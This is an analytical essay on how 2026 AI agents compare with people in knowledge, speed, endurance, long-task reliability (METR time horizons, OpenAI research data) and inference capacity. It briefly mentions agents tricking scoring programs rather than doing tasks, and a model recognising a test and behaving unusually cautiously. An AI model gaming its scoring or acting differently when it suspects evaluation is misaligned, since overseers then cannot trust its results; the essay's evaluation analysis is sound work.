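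Repeated attempts help only if they don't all fail in the same way. Cotra asked Narayanan whether he would change his mind if an agent could reliably shop or plan a wedding by checking everything three times, even if this made it slow and expensive. He said this would be very convincing, but that he had seen no sign in 2025 that more computing power alone could make agents reliable. If an agent is wrong 5% of the time and its mistakes are independent, the majority answer from three attempts is wrong only 0.7% of the time. If it makes the same mistake on every attempt, the error rate stays at 5%. KataGo's failure to detect the ring is much closer to the second case.

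Finally, failed attempts must not do much damage. Cotra and Narayanan discussed why AI tools that write research reports were more useful in 2025 than agents that shop online. Narayanan's explanation was that a report doesn't commit the user to anything, whereas a shopping agent's mistakes can be costly. A user can ask for ten reports and throw away nine, but an agent that books ten flights to find the right one has spent money on all ten.

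## Knowledge, speed and endurance compared with people

Speed and repeated attempts can replace judgement only if AI systems are much faster and more persistent than people. They are much faster at work with text, and their knowledge covers far more subjects than any person's. But they lose most of their lead in speed when they have to operate a computer through its screen. They can run for days without a break, though whether their work stays good for that long depends heavily on the task.

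### Breadth of knowledge

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions in dozens of subjects, from mathematics to the humanities, written by about 1,000 experts. The organisers tested every question on leading models and rejected any that a model could answer (University of Sydney, 2026). In early 2025, OpenAI's most powerful model scored 8%. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had scored 55.5% on Artificial Analysis's *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*, which leaves out the questions with images.

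Models do somewhat better when they can search the web. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists scores of 57.2% for Astra and 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1. But Zoom AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* warns that search engines have indexed copies of the exam, so a model may find an answer instead of working it out.

No single person could do well on this exam. If it covered 50 subjects equally, a specialist who answered every question in two of them and none in the rest would score 4%. But the experts who wrote the questions would together get nearly all of them right. The best models score far higher than any individual could, but well below what the whole group would. They would presumably score higher if the organisers hadn't removed the questions that earlier models could answer.

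GPQA Diamond consists of the 198 hardest questions from the science test GPQA. Artificial Analysis gives measured human baselines of 65% for experts with PhDs and 34% for skilled people from other fields with web access. Astra scored 96.0%, and the five other models in OpenAI's comparison all scored above 92%. The best models of early 2024 scored around 50%, but OpenAI's o1 had overtaken the experts by September of that year. The experts answered questions in their own fields, so 65% is roughly what a team with one expert per subject would get. The models' lead on questions of this kind therefore holds against a team as well as against one person.

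The strongest doubt about this knowledge concerns what a model does when it doesn't know something. Artificial Analysis tests this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions that a model may decline to answer. Its hallucination rate $h$ is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right:

$$h = \frac{w}{w+d}$$

Here $w$ is the number of wrong answers and $d$ the number of questions declined. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Opus 5 had a rate of 50% in July 2026. This means it gave wrong answers to half of the questions it didn't get right, not that half of all its answers were wrong. At that rate, a model that gets 60 of 100 questions right gives 20 wrong answers and declines 20 questions, while one that gets 90 right gives only five wrong answers.

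Opus 5's rate was 14 points higher than its predecessor Opus 4.8's, because it answered more often when it was uncertain. Its overall score on the test, which adds points for correct answers and subtracts them for wrong ones, was still 7 points higher. A model can therefore learn more facts while becoming worse at recognising what it doesn't know. In the experiment by Loru and colleagues, people were better at this than models.

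OpenAI reports a much lower figure for Astra, 4.2%, down from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures come from an internal test that appears to count false claims about the model's own capabilities, so they are weak evidence of how often Astra invents a date or a court case.

Invented facts reduce the value of a model's broad knowledge most in subjects the user knows little about, which is where the user needs that knowledge most. A chemist will probably notice a false statement about chemistry but is less likely to notice one about tax law, even though the chemist gains more from the model's knowledge of tax law.

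### Reading and writing

In *How many words do we read per minute?* (2019), the psychologist Marc Brysbaert combined 190 studies with a total of 18,573 participants. He found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most between 175 and 300. At the average rate, a 100,000-word book takes seven hours.

People can't read much faster than this because of how their eyes work. The eye stops four or five times a second and takes in only seven or eight letters clearly at each stop. Four stops a second at seven letters each come to about 280 words a minute. Brysbaert cites a review by Rayner and colleagues, who concluded that nobody can read more than 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding.

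Claude Opus 5 writes 52.8 tokens a second, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus* (2026). This is about 2,400 words a minute, ten times as fast as people read silently and 13 times as fast as they read aloud (183 words a minute). People compose new text more slowly than they read aloud, so the gap in writing speed is larger still.

Models read even faster than they write. They write one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it, but they can process many input tokens at once. Opus 5 accepts up to a million tokens of input, or about 750,000 words, which would take an average person more than 50 hours to read. Reading speed depends on the hardware, but even a model that took five minutes to process this input would read 150,000 words a minute, over 600 times the human rate. A million tokens of input would cost $10 at OpenAI's standard price for Astra.

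Customers can also buy a faster version of the same model, which an employer can't do with a person. Anthropic sells a version of Claude Fable 5.2 that is 2.5 times as fast as the standard one for twice the price, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

Users can get useful text more slowly than a model writes, because reasoning models may write thousands of tokens of working before they answer. If Opus 5 wrote 10,000 tokens of reasoning before a 500-token reply, the user would wait more than three minutes for about 375 words, which a person who knew the answer could say in two minutes.

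### Understanding very long texts

Reading quickly is useful only if the model understands what it reads, and tests of very long inputs mostly measure whether it can find specific information. In the version of OpenAI's MRCR test that companies report, a long conversation contains eight nearly identical requests, such as for a poem on the same subject, and the model has to reproduce the reply to a specified one. On inputs of between 512,000 and a million tokens, Astra scored 96.3%, up from 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

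GraphWalks is harder because the answer is spread across the input. The model gets a long list of connections between points and has to follow them from a starting point. At a million tokens, Claude Fable 5 scored 79.4% and Opus 4.8 scored 68.1%, according to figures jc-aiwiki collected from Anthropic's system card.

In Ronald Carver's theory of reading, people read ordinary text at about 300 words a minute and scan for a particular word at about 650. Brysbaert found no evidence for most of Carver's reading speeds but accepted the difference between reading and scanning. MRCR is closer to scanning, though the model also has to keep track of the order of the requests. A model could do well on both tests and still not notice that the last chapter of a novel contradicts the second. Artificial Analysis tests reasoning about real documents, but they are at most 100,000 tokens long, a tenth of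 what the newest models accept.

A person who spent 50 hours reading 750,000 words would forget most of the wording, so models are almost certainly better than people at finding and reproducing passages. There is much less evidence that models understand the whole text as well as a careful reader would.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes results from an exercise in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that suggest how this affects research. Participants had 16 hours for a scientific planning task, in one of two scenarios. In each scenario, at least 13 of the 16 participants said they couldn't have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would have taken 15 working days, so the model may have made the work about seven times faster.

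However, none of the submissions scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. A model can read a whole field's papers in an afternoon and still misjudge which ones matter. Anthropic found the model very useful for reviewing literature, but it sometimes cited work with only a shallow connection to the problem and overestimated how new a small variation was.

### Reactions and screens

Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-5 at 3 out of 10 for speed, the same as GPT-4. Each of the ten tests was worth one point, and both models earned the points for reading, writing and simple arithmetic. The other seven tests included finding a target in an image, responding to a signal and drawing as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds. GPT-5 earned none of these seven points because it processed images and sound slowly and often took a long time to answer in its thinking mode.

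The score is also low because the points for each ability are capped. A model that reads 600 times as fast as a person gets the same single point for reading as one that reads at human speed, so the total is a poor guide to how much text a model can read in a day.

GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models might earn more points, but some are still slow to start responding. *Behold Mythos!* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 took 108 seconds to produce its first token. An average person could read about 430 words in that time. A person can press a button in response to a light in about a quarter of a second.

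Delays add up when an agent operates a computer through its screen. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests this with 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must submit an expense claim on an old website. It has to read a tutorial, find the right amount among messy receipts, check emails and a bank account, and respond to a new message that changes the task halfway through.

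OpenAI estimates that Astra needs roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A person needs 1.6 hours, so Astra appears to be 2.4 times as fast. But OpenAI simulated the timings and used only the tasks that work without internet access. Astra's score of 72.6% also includes credit for partly finished tasks, whereas the human time is for finishing them. If a person had to do the remaining 27% at the normal human pace, it would take another 26 minutes. The job would then take 66 minutes instead of 96, plus the time needed to find out what Astra had missed.

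The number of steps explains much of the lost speed. Claude Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318 tool calls per task, such as a click, a command or another look at the screen. An agent that made 300 calls in 40 minutes would average eight seconds per call, while a person often needs about a second for a click. In some tasks, the screen also changes between when the agent looks and when it acts.

Agents are improving quickly at using a screen. In June 2026, the best agent that XLANG Lab tested fully completed 20.6% of the tasks. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 fully completed 55% on OSWorld 2.1, a later version of the benchmark, and scored 89% with partial credit, according to Mowshowitz. Whether agents are faster than people still depends on how one counts the agents' unfinished tasks.

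### Runs of hours and days

A person works for perhaps eight hours, sleeps, and carries on the next morning with a fair memory of the day before. People can keep this up for a long time. The mathematician Andrew Wiles, for example, spent a year repairing a gap in his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. An AI agent doesn't need sleep, but it can take only a limited amount of text into account at once, and a long job eventually exceeds that limit.

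The model usually deals with this by summarising its work and continuing from the summary. OpenAI acknowledges that each summary may leave out details, such as why an attempted repair to a program failed. In Codex, OpenAI's software for running agents, Astra can now also keep separate notes and search its earlier work for details missing from the summaries. This is a little more like a person using a notebook, though the agent still has to search for the right thing.

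The number of hours that agents run is easy to misread. In OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), the heaviest 1% of users at the company ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day. This requires at least three agents working at the same time, and it doesn't show how long any of them could continue alone. By May 2026, about a quarter of sampled individual users had given Codex at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours. A language model estimated those times, and the figure counts requests, whether or not the agent succeeded. (Time horizons don't measure an agent's running time either.)

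One of the longest documented runs produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathematicians already accepted Wiles's proof, but nobody had written out every step in a form a computer could verify. In 2024, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard started a project to do this, which people expected to take years. Anthropic reports that dozens of Claude agents completed a proof in 11 days in 2026. They proved about 30,000 intermediate theorems and wrote 13 million lines for Lean, a program that checks proofs. People's only mathematical help was an occasional instruction about what to do next.

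In several early attempts, the agents made some progress but then lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after the researchers moved the project to Prove2Me, a platform that kept much of the project's memory outside the model. It stored a map of which theorems depended on which others, which agents could use to decide what to prove next. They could also search descriptions of finished theorems instead of proving them again.

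Lean also rejected any step that didn't follow, so a mistake could not carry into the rest of the proof. Few kinds of work have such a checker. An early mistake in a business plan, for example, may go unnoticed until the money runs out.

The run was also expensive. The agents produced about six billion tokens, which would cost $300,000 at OpenAI's standard price for Astra's output. A long run may only mean that fewer agents shared the work. Mowshowitz reports that a team of 1,000 agents later completed the same proof in 30 hours, compared with 11 days for this run.

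According to Anthropic, an employee who is not a mathematician asked an unreleased version of Claude to make a serious attempt at the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. The employee told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half directing about 60 other agents. This led to a new mathematical bound but not a proof of the hypothesis. Few people would try 650 ideas before changing their approach, but Claude needed a person to restart the work.

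Evidence from work without a checker is less favourable. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens and uses its own notes to improve its work. But its successor, Fable 5.2, did poorly on Vending-Bench, an Andon Labs test in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. Mowshowitz quotes Andon Labs' finding that the model had trouble with its memory and paid 40% more for its stock. The model also recognised the test and suspected that its suppliers' failures were traps. This made it unusually cautious, so the result is only moderate evidence that its abilities declined over time.

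AI agents don't tire, but the best results from long runs come from projects with good records and automatic checks, which make up for some of what an agent forgets or gets wrong. Without these, a person may still be more dependable over a month, despite needing sleep.

### The ciphers of autumn 2026

Deciphering a letter to one of Napoleon's generals drew on all three advantages. In March 1809, the headquarters of Eugène de Beauharnais, Napoleon's stepson, wrote in code to Auguste de Marmont, whose troops were cut off on the Adriatic coast. Nobody had fully read the letter since. In September 2026, the engineer Carter Church gave GPT-6 Astra one prompt and one blurry scan of it, and had a solution six hours later. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’*, an AFP report, says the job could have taken weeks without digital tools.

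The scan showed about 1,300 handwritten signs, of 155 different kinds. Common letters of the alphabet had several signs each, which made the code much harder to break by counting how often each sign appeared. According to Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon*, Astra searched the web and found a partial key by the historian Daniel Tant, which gave the meaning of 33 signs and covered about a third of the letter. Tant had apparently catalogued the key under the name of a different general, Grammont, and nobody had connected it with this letter.

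Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT-6 Astra cracks 217-year-old Napoleonic code in just six hours* reports that Astra then wrote a program to work out the remaining signs. The program used simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a guess and mostly keeps the ones that improve it. The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* notes that transcribing old handwriting and breaking codes are normally jobs for different specialists. Church needed to learn very little about codebreaking or the period.

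Breadth of knowledge and skill probably mattered more here than brilliance. Some expert could have done each step, but the work required someone who could read the signs, find an obscure key and write a suitable program, and who was willing to make the effort. Church said that AI mainly brings "persistence" and that historians leave many such ciphers alone because they have more important problems. Comparing six hours with weeks may exaggerate the gap in speed, since a codebreaker with Tant's key and modern software would have needed less time than one without digital tools.

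The solution is probably right. Napoleon's letter to his stepson survives and describes what the message should contain, and a wrong key would be very unlikely to produce sensible French that matched that description. Five signs remain uncertain because each appears only once. Cryptic texts without such evidence would be a harder test of whether a model was inventing its reading.

Satoshi Tomokiyo, a patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved historical ciphers, said that people had used AI to crack most of the list since mid-September. Some difficult ciphers could stay unsolved for years because AI has less related material to work with.

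The six hours also exclude the human work of checking the solution. Church spent several evenings going over it and then asked Tomokiyo to verify it. He told Live Science that confirming a solution is far harder than generating possible ones.

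## Reliability on long tasks

An agent that runs for days may still be unable to finish a job that takes a person a few hours. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of the jobs they can finish by how long those jobs take a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives its latest figures. In November, public models had 50% time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, which means the best model would complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours. In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour, and METR estimates that horizons are now doubling every 3.6 months.

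Employers usually expect people to finish far more than half of their assignments, though. Data from AI companies also suggest that agents do worse on real research tasks than on METR's.

### From timed people to a time horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes people. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity with an average of about five years' experience. They get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents and work as quickly as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so a task that three people finish in one, two and four hours counts as a two-hour task.

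Each agent then tries each task six times. Reviewers check for runs in which the agent tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $P(t)$ is the chance that the agent completes a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ is the steepness of the curve. If the curve is steep, the agent completes nearly all tasks shorter than $h$ and almost none that are longer, whereas if it is shallow, the agent fails at many short tasks but completes some very long ones. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve crosses 80%.

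A task has to be a single piece of work that is hard to split up. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as one-hour tasks, and a search through a huge document also counts as a set of short tasks if many people could divide the work. Some of the work where AI most outperforms people, such as screening citations for the Cochrane reviews, therefore adds nothing to a model's time horizon. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated program, where each fix reveals a new problem.

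*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of about 50 minutes. A later version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025), put o3's horizon at about 110 minutes. Both versions found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January and got a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. Growth has clearly been faster since 2023 than before. The November figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, falls between those two, so it doesn't show that growth sped up again during 2026.

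The horizons are much less certain than their growth. The January set had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person at least eight hours. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. It gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that by April, the best estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66. METR had begun to run out of tasks the models couldn't do. In May, it warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable with those tasks, so it needed the harder ones it used in November.

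Horizon estimates also depend on choices in the analysis. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a statistical mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler, a LessWrong contributor, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3 if the people METR timed were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals by about as much as people differ from each other. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise the horizons by 28 to 47%.

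One possible bias could also affect the growth rate. If METR's strongest people worked on its hardest tasks, the recorded times for those tasks would be shorter than a typical professional would need. The horizons estimated for recent models would then be too low, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the estimate. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test this.

### How errors add up

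Suppose an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour's worth of work. Its chance of completing a task of length $t$ is then

$$P(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

and the longest task it completes with probability $p$ is

$$t_p = h\,\frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}$$

An agent with a 27-hour horizon has about a 2.5% chance of failing in each hour. That sounds fairly reliable, but it adds up:

| Success rate | Task length if $h$ is 27 hours | Task length if $h$ is 4 hours 49 minutes |
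|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 93 minutes |
| 95% | 2 hours | 21 minutes |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 4 minutes |

An agent would need a 50% horizon of about 550 hours, or almost 14 working weeks, to complete 99% of eight-hour tasks. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow from 27 to 550 hours in about 16 months.

Only uncorrected mistakes make an agent fail, which helps explain such fast growth. If an agent starts to notice and repair half of its fatal mistakes, its horizon doubles at every success rate. If it repairs 90% of them, its horizon grows tenfold, even if it makes mistakes as often as before. A proof checker such as Lean lengthens an agent's horizon in this way.

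The second column of figures in the table allows a test of the model. In late 2025, before the January revision, METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. A constant failure rate predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR reported 27 minutes. The agent was much less reliable on short tasks than its performance on long ones suggested.

The most likely reason is that tasks of the same length are not equally hard for an agent. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to its horizon at the time. GPT-5 completed about a third of them on every attempt, failed another third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest.

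Such differences lower the 80% horizon. In an invented example, an agent has a 50% horizon of 20 hours on familiar tasks and one hour on unfamiliar ones, with equal numbers of each at every length. Its overall 50% horizon is about 3.2 hours. If its failure rate were constant across all tasks, its 80% horizon would be 63 minutes, but it is only 41 minutes because the agent fails at many of the unfamiliar tasks even when they are short. On familiar tasks alone, its 80% horizon is more than six hours, so a user who can tell the two kinds apart can rely on the agent for tasks much longer than its overall 80% horizon. However, the jagged frontier often makes the two kinds hard to tell apart.

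Newer AI systems seem to fit the constant-rate model better. Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of about 16 hours in METR's May chart, as Marcus notes in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. The constant-rate model would then predict an 80% horizon of 5.2 hours, and the chart showed about four. This is weak evidence, because 16 hours was the limit of what METR could measure reliably at the time.

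These two models allow a rough estimate of the 80% horizon that corresponds to a 50% horizon of 27 hours. It is 2.5 hours if the curve has the same shape as Opus 4.5's, nearly seven if it has the same shape as Mythos Preview's, and 8.7 if the failure rate is constant. The best public models can therefore probably complete four out of five METR-style tasks that would take a skilled person some length of time between a few hours and a full working day.

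Estimates of 99% horizons are close to guesswork. For Opus 4.5, the curve that fits its 50% and 80% horizons gives a 99% horizon of seven seconds, while assuming a constant failure rate gives four minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because, it says, they would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects horizons at high reliability to grow about as fast as those at 50% and 80%, but it infers this from the similarity of those two trends.

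### Real tasks at OpenAI and Google

The most direct evidence on real work, rather than tests like METR's, comes from the AI companies. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) examined tasks that the company's researchers gave to coding agents. An AI classifier judged whether each agent succeeded, and the company grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have taken. Success rates rose between January and July in several groups, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention.

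An intervention doesn't prove that the agent would otherwise have failed. A researcher may correct a small problem that the agent would have found an hour later, or change their mind about what they want. Still, success with a person's help differs from success in METR's tests, where the agent works alone. OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI defines the intern as working under human direction, so the two findings are compatible.

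In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated how often AI agents succeed at tasks without any intervention. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23 to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied widely by kind of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs, 69% for communication, 58% for analysis, 43% for building research infrastructure and 25% for writing the software that serves models to users.

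In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses the OpenAI data and a similar chart from Google to argue that the well-known time horizons are badly misleading about real work. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and broken tools. He also argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's chart predicted.

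Naam puts the gap between benchmark and reality at a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. For OpenAI, this means comparing 16 minutes with a benchmark horizon of almost nine hours. Naam derived the nine-hour figure from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, using a rule of thumb that five more points double the 80% horizon; METR did not measure it. If the true benchmark horizon were only four hours, as METR's chart showed for Mythos Preview, the factor for OpenAI would be 15. OpenAI's agents in October were probably better than Mythos Preview, so the real factor may well lie between 15 and 33.

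OpenAI's published percentages also allow a rough comparison at a 50% success rate. The table below is based on a curve like METR's, fitted through each month's two success rates, treating the groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success without help, 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success without help, 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
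| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Each curve has only two points, and the 80% horizons are far outside the range of the data, so the close agreement with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck. The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, somewhat slower than METR's 3.6 months, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. Naam's claim about slow growth therefore looks right for high reliability but much weaker for a 50% chance of success.

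Tasks that nobody could complete might explain the difference. Suppose 15% of researchers' requests are impossible or too vague, and that on the rest an agent has a 27-hour horizon with a constant failure rate. Overall success can then never exceed 85%. To reach 80% overall, the agent has to complete 94% of the feasible tasks, so its 80% horizon falls from 8.7 hours to 2.4. If 20% of the requests were impossible, there would be no 80% horizon, however good the agent became. Naam's adjustment is meant to deal with this, but the result depends heavily on the assumed share of impossible requests.

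The company data have other weaknesses. OpenAI estimated how long tasks would take people, whereas METR timed people on many of its tasks. In its September analysis, OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, and they may delegate harder ones as agents improve. The October agents would then face harder tasks than the March agents did, which would hide some of the improvement. Google published figures for only one period, so they can't be used to measure growth.

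### Witkin's critique and METR's replies

Nathan Witkin makes the broadest criticism of METR's measure in *Against the METR graph*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer. He argues that we can learn "almost nothing" from the results about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers.

The first is that the tasks are unrealistic, as METR's own researchers acknowledge. A program must be able to score every task, which leaves little room for open-ended work or value judgements. The agent never has to cooperate or compete with anyone. Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource, or involve severe consequences for a single mistake. An agent in METR's tests can usually try something else after a mistake, unlike a person who deletes a customer's database or sends a rude email to a supplier.

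METR agrees that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, and its experiments support Witkin on this. Agents did worse on the messier tasks in its original study. METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested agents on 18 real problems from two large open-source software projects. The problems had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The agents did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole than when it used automatic tests, since a program can pass its tests and still be unusable to the people who have to maintain it.

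Witkin's second complaint is that the people METR timed are an extremely small and biased sample of its researchers' peers. METR replies that they are skilled professionals, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. This addresses doubts about their competence better than it addresses the charge of bias. The more important problem may be that they are new to each task. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, and says its times probably overstate how long a task would take someone who already knew the project.

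Differences in how well people know the work could explain much of the gap between METR's figures and OpenAI's. Naam mentions an estimate that an expert who knows the field may be up to ten times faster than the people METR timed. At that speed, a task that takes a newcomer 27 hours would take the expert 2.7 hours, which is close to the 2.2-hour horizon implied by OpenAI's October data. The two sets of figures would then roughly agree at 50%, after adjusting for this difference. However, the estimate is an upper limit, and OpenAI doesn't say how familiar its imagined person is with the work. The difference also can't explain the whole gap at 80% unless Naam's benchmark figure is too high.

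Witkin's "almost nothing" now looks too strong, though he wrote in January, before the OpenAI data existed. Agents at OpenAI also succeed less often on longer tasks, and their success rates have risen quickly. METR's chart apparently captured both patterns even though its tasks are artificial. Witkin's critique is much stronger against people who read a 27-hour horizon as the ability to do any 27-hour job. METR also rejects that reading, and expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

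The November update included some tasks that require judgement, and models did poorly on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Companies can train models on coding and mathematics by letting a program reward correct answers, but nobody has an automatic way to tell whether a research direction is good. However, Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, so this weakness may be temporary.

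### What a failure costs

Marcus objects that succeeding half the time is a low bar, and that a chart based on it doesn't address reliability, which he considers the main problem with generative AI. He adds that software engineers may oversee projects lasting months or years, so even a two-day task is a small part of their job.

Whether a 50% success rate is good enough depends mostly on what it costs to find out whether the agent has failed. Suppose a person charges $100 an hour and needs 27 hours for a task, or $2,700 in total. An agent costs $200 per attempt and succeeds half the time. A manager who tries the agent first, and hires the person only if it fails, pays $200 plus the cost of checking plus, on average, half of $2,700. This is cheaper than hiring the person right away if checking costs less than $1,150, or 11.5 hours of the person's time. Checking a formal proof costs almost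 nothing, but checking a research plan can take an expert nearly as long as writing one. According to TechRadar, OpenAI found that apparently finished assignments can contain mistakes that take people a lot of work to correct.

In July 2026, METR introduced a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget beyond which a person is better value than an AI agent. GPT-5's results suggest one way such a limit could arise. If an agent always completes a third of tasks, never completes another third, and has an even chance on the rest, one attempt succeeds half the time. A second attempt raises the total to 58%, and ten attempts bring it to just under 67%, but no budget can raise it above two-thirds. A person who gets stuck can spend another week learning what they need, so extra spending keeps producing progress for longer.

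The expenditure horizon helps show whether speed and copies can make up for a weakness, because a budget can pay for a faster model or many attempts. Time horizons do not show this directly, because they measure the length of the tasks a model can complete and may not show whether a task cost ten dollars or ten thousand. An expenditure horizon also rises when prices fall, even if the models are no more capable.

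### Measuring the gap

The time real work will take to catch up with the benchmark depends more on the growth rate than on the size of the gap. The gap is a factor of 33, or about five doublings. If the 80% horizon in real work doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach today's benchmark level in a year and a half. At the rate implied by the rough OpenAI curves, from 13 to 16 minutes in seven months, it would take almost eight years. Forecasts of when agents could run research projects alone therefore differ widely depending on which trend they assume, and a few months of data from one company aren't enough to establish which trend is right.

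A better measurement would start from a random sample of real assignments at a company, drawn before anyone had decided whether to give them to an agent. Employees who know the project would do some of them without AI, and agents would do the same ones without help. Reviewers who didn't know whether a person or an agent had done the work would judge whether it was usable. The company would count both employees' and agents' failures, so that impossible requests counted equally against both. Outside contractors would also do some of the assignments, to show how much of the gap comes from METR's use of newcomers.

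Repeating this every few months with the same sampling method would show whether the 80% horizon in real work is almost flat. It would also measure how often competent people succeed at the same tasks, which is missing from both METR's chart and Naam's comparison. An agent that completes 80% of four-hour assignments would be nearly as reliable as employees if they finish 85% as requested, but would fail 20 times as often as they do if they finish 99%.

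## Many copies working together

An agent that fails one assignment in five could still outdo any human team if a company can run a million copies of it. This depends on how many copies the available inference compute can run and how much each extra copy adds.

### How many copies can run

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had enough hardware to run about seven million "digital workers" on the tasks its models could do. The estimate starts from the number of tokens GPT-5 produced each day, which Epoch AI calculated in two ways. The first was based on hardware. OpenAI was probably running its models on the equivalent of 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips, enough to produce 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. The second was based on usage. ChatGPT was sending about four billion messages a day, and at 4,000 tokens each, plus another 25% for companies that used the model in their own software,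 that makes 20 trillion tokens. Combining the two methods gave a median of 19 trillion.

Converting tokens into days of human work is much harder. Epoch AI first assumed that people think at about 380 words a minute. That comes to roughly 240,000 tokens over eight hours, so 19 trillion tokens would equal 80 million workers. Its second method used METR's tasks, on which GPT-5 needed 100,000 to a million tokens for each hour a person would need. At that rate, an eight-hour day would take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI would have had the equivalent of 2.4 to 24 million workers. Combining both methods gives a median of seven million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

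The range is so wide partly because the right conversion depends on the task. For example, GPT-5 can translate a page with far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest. Another common method, dividing a company's computing power by an estimate of the human brain's, gives only about 100,000 workers for OpenAI.

Even if the estimate of seven million is right, OpenAI could not have put that many workers on a project of its own, because its customers were already using the tokens. The models also could not have replaced seven million employees. Epoch AI stresses that people can do many tasks that the models couldn't do with any amount of inference compute.

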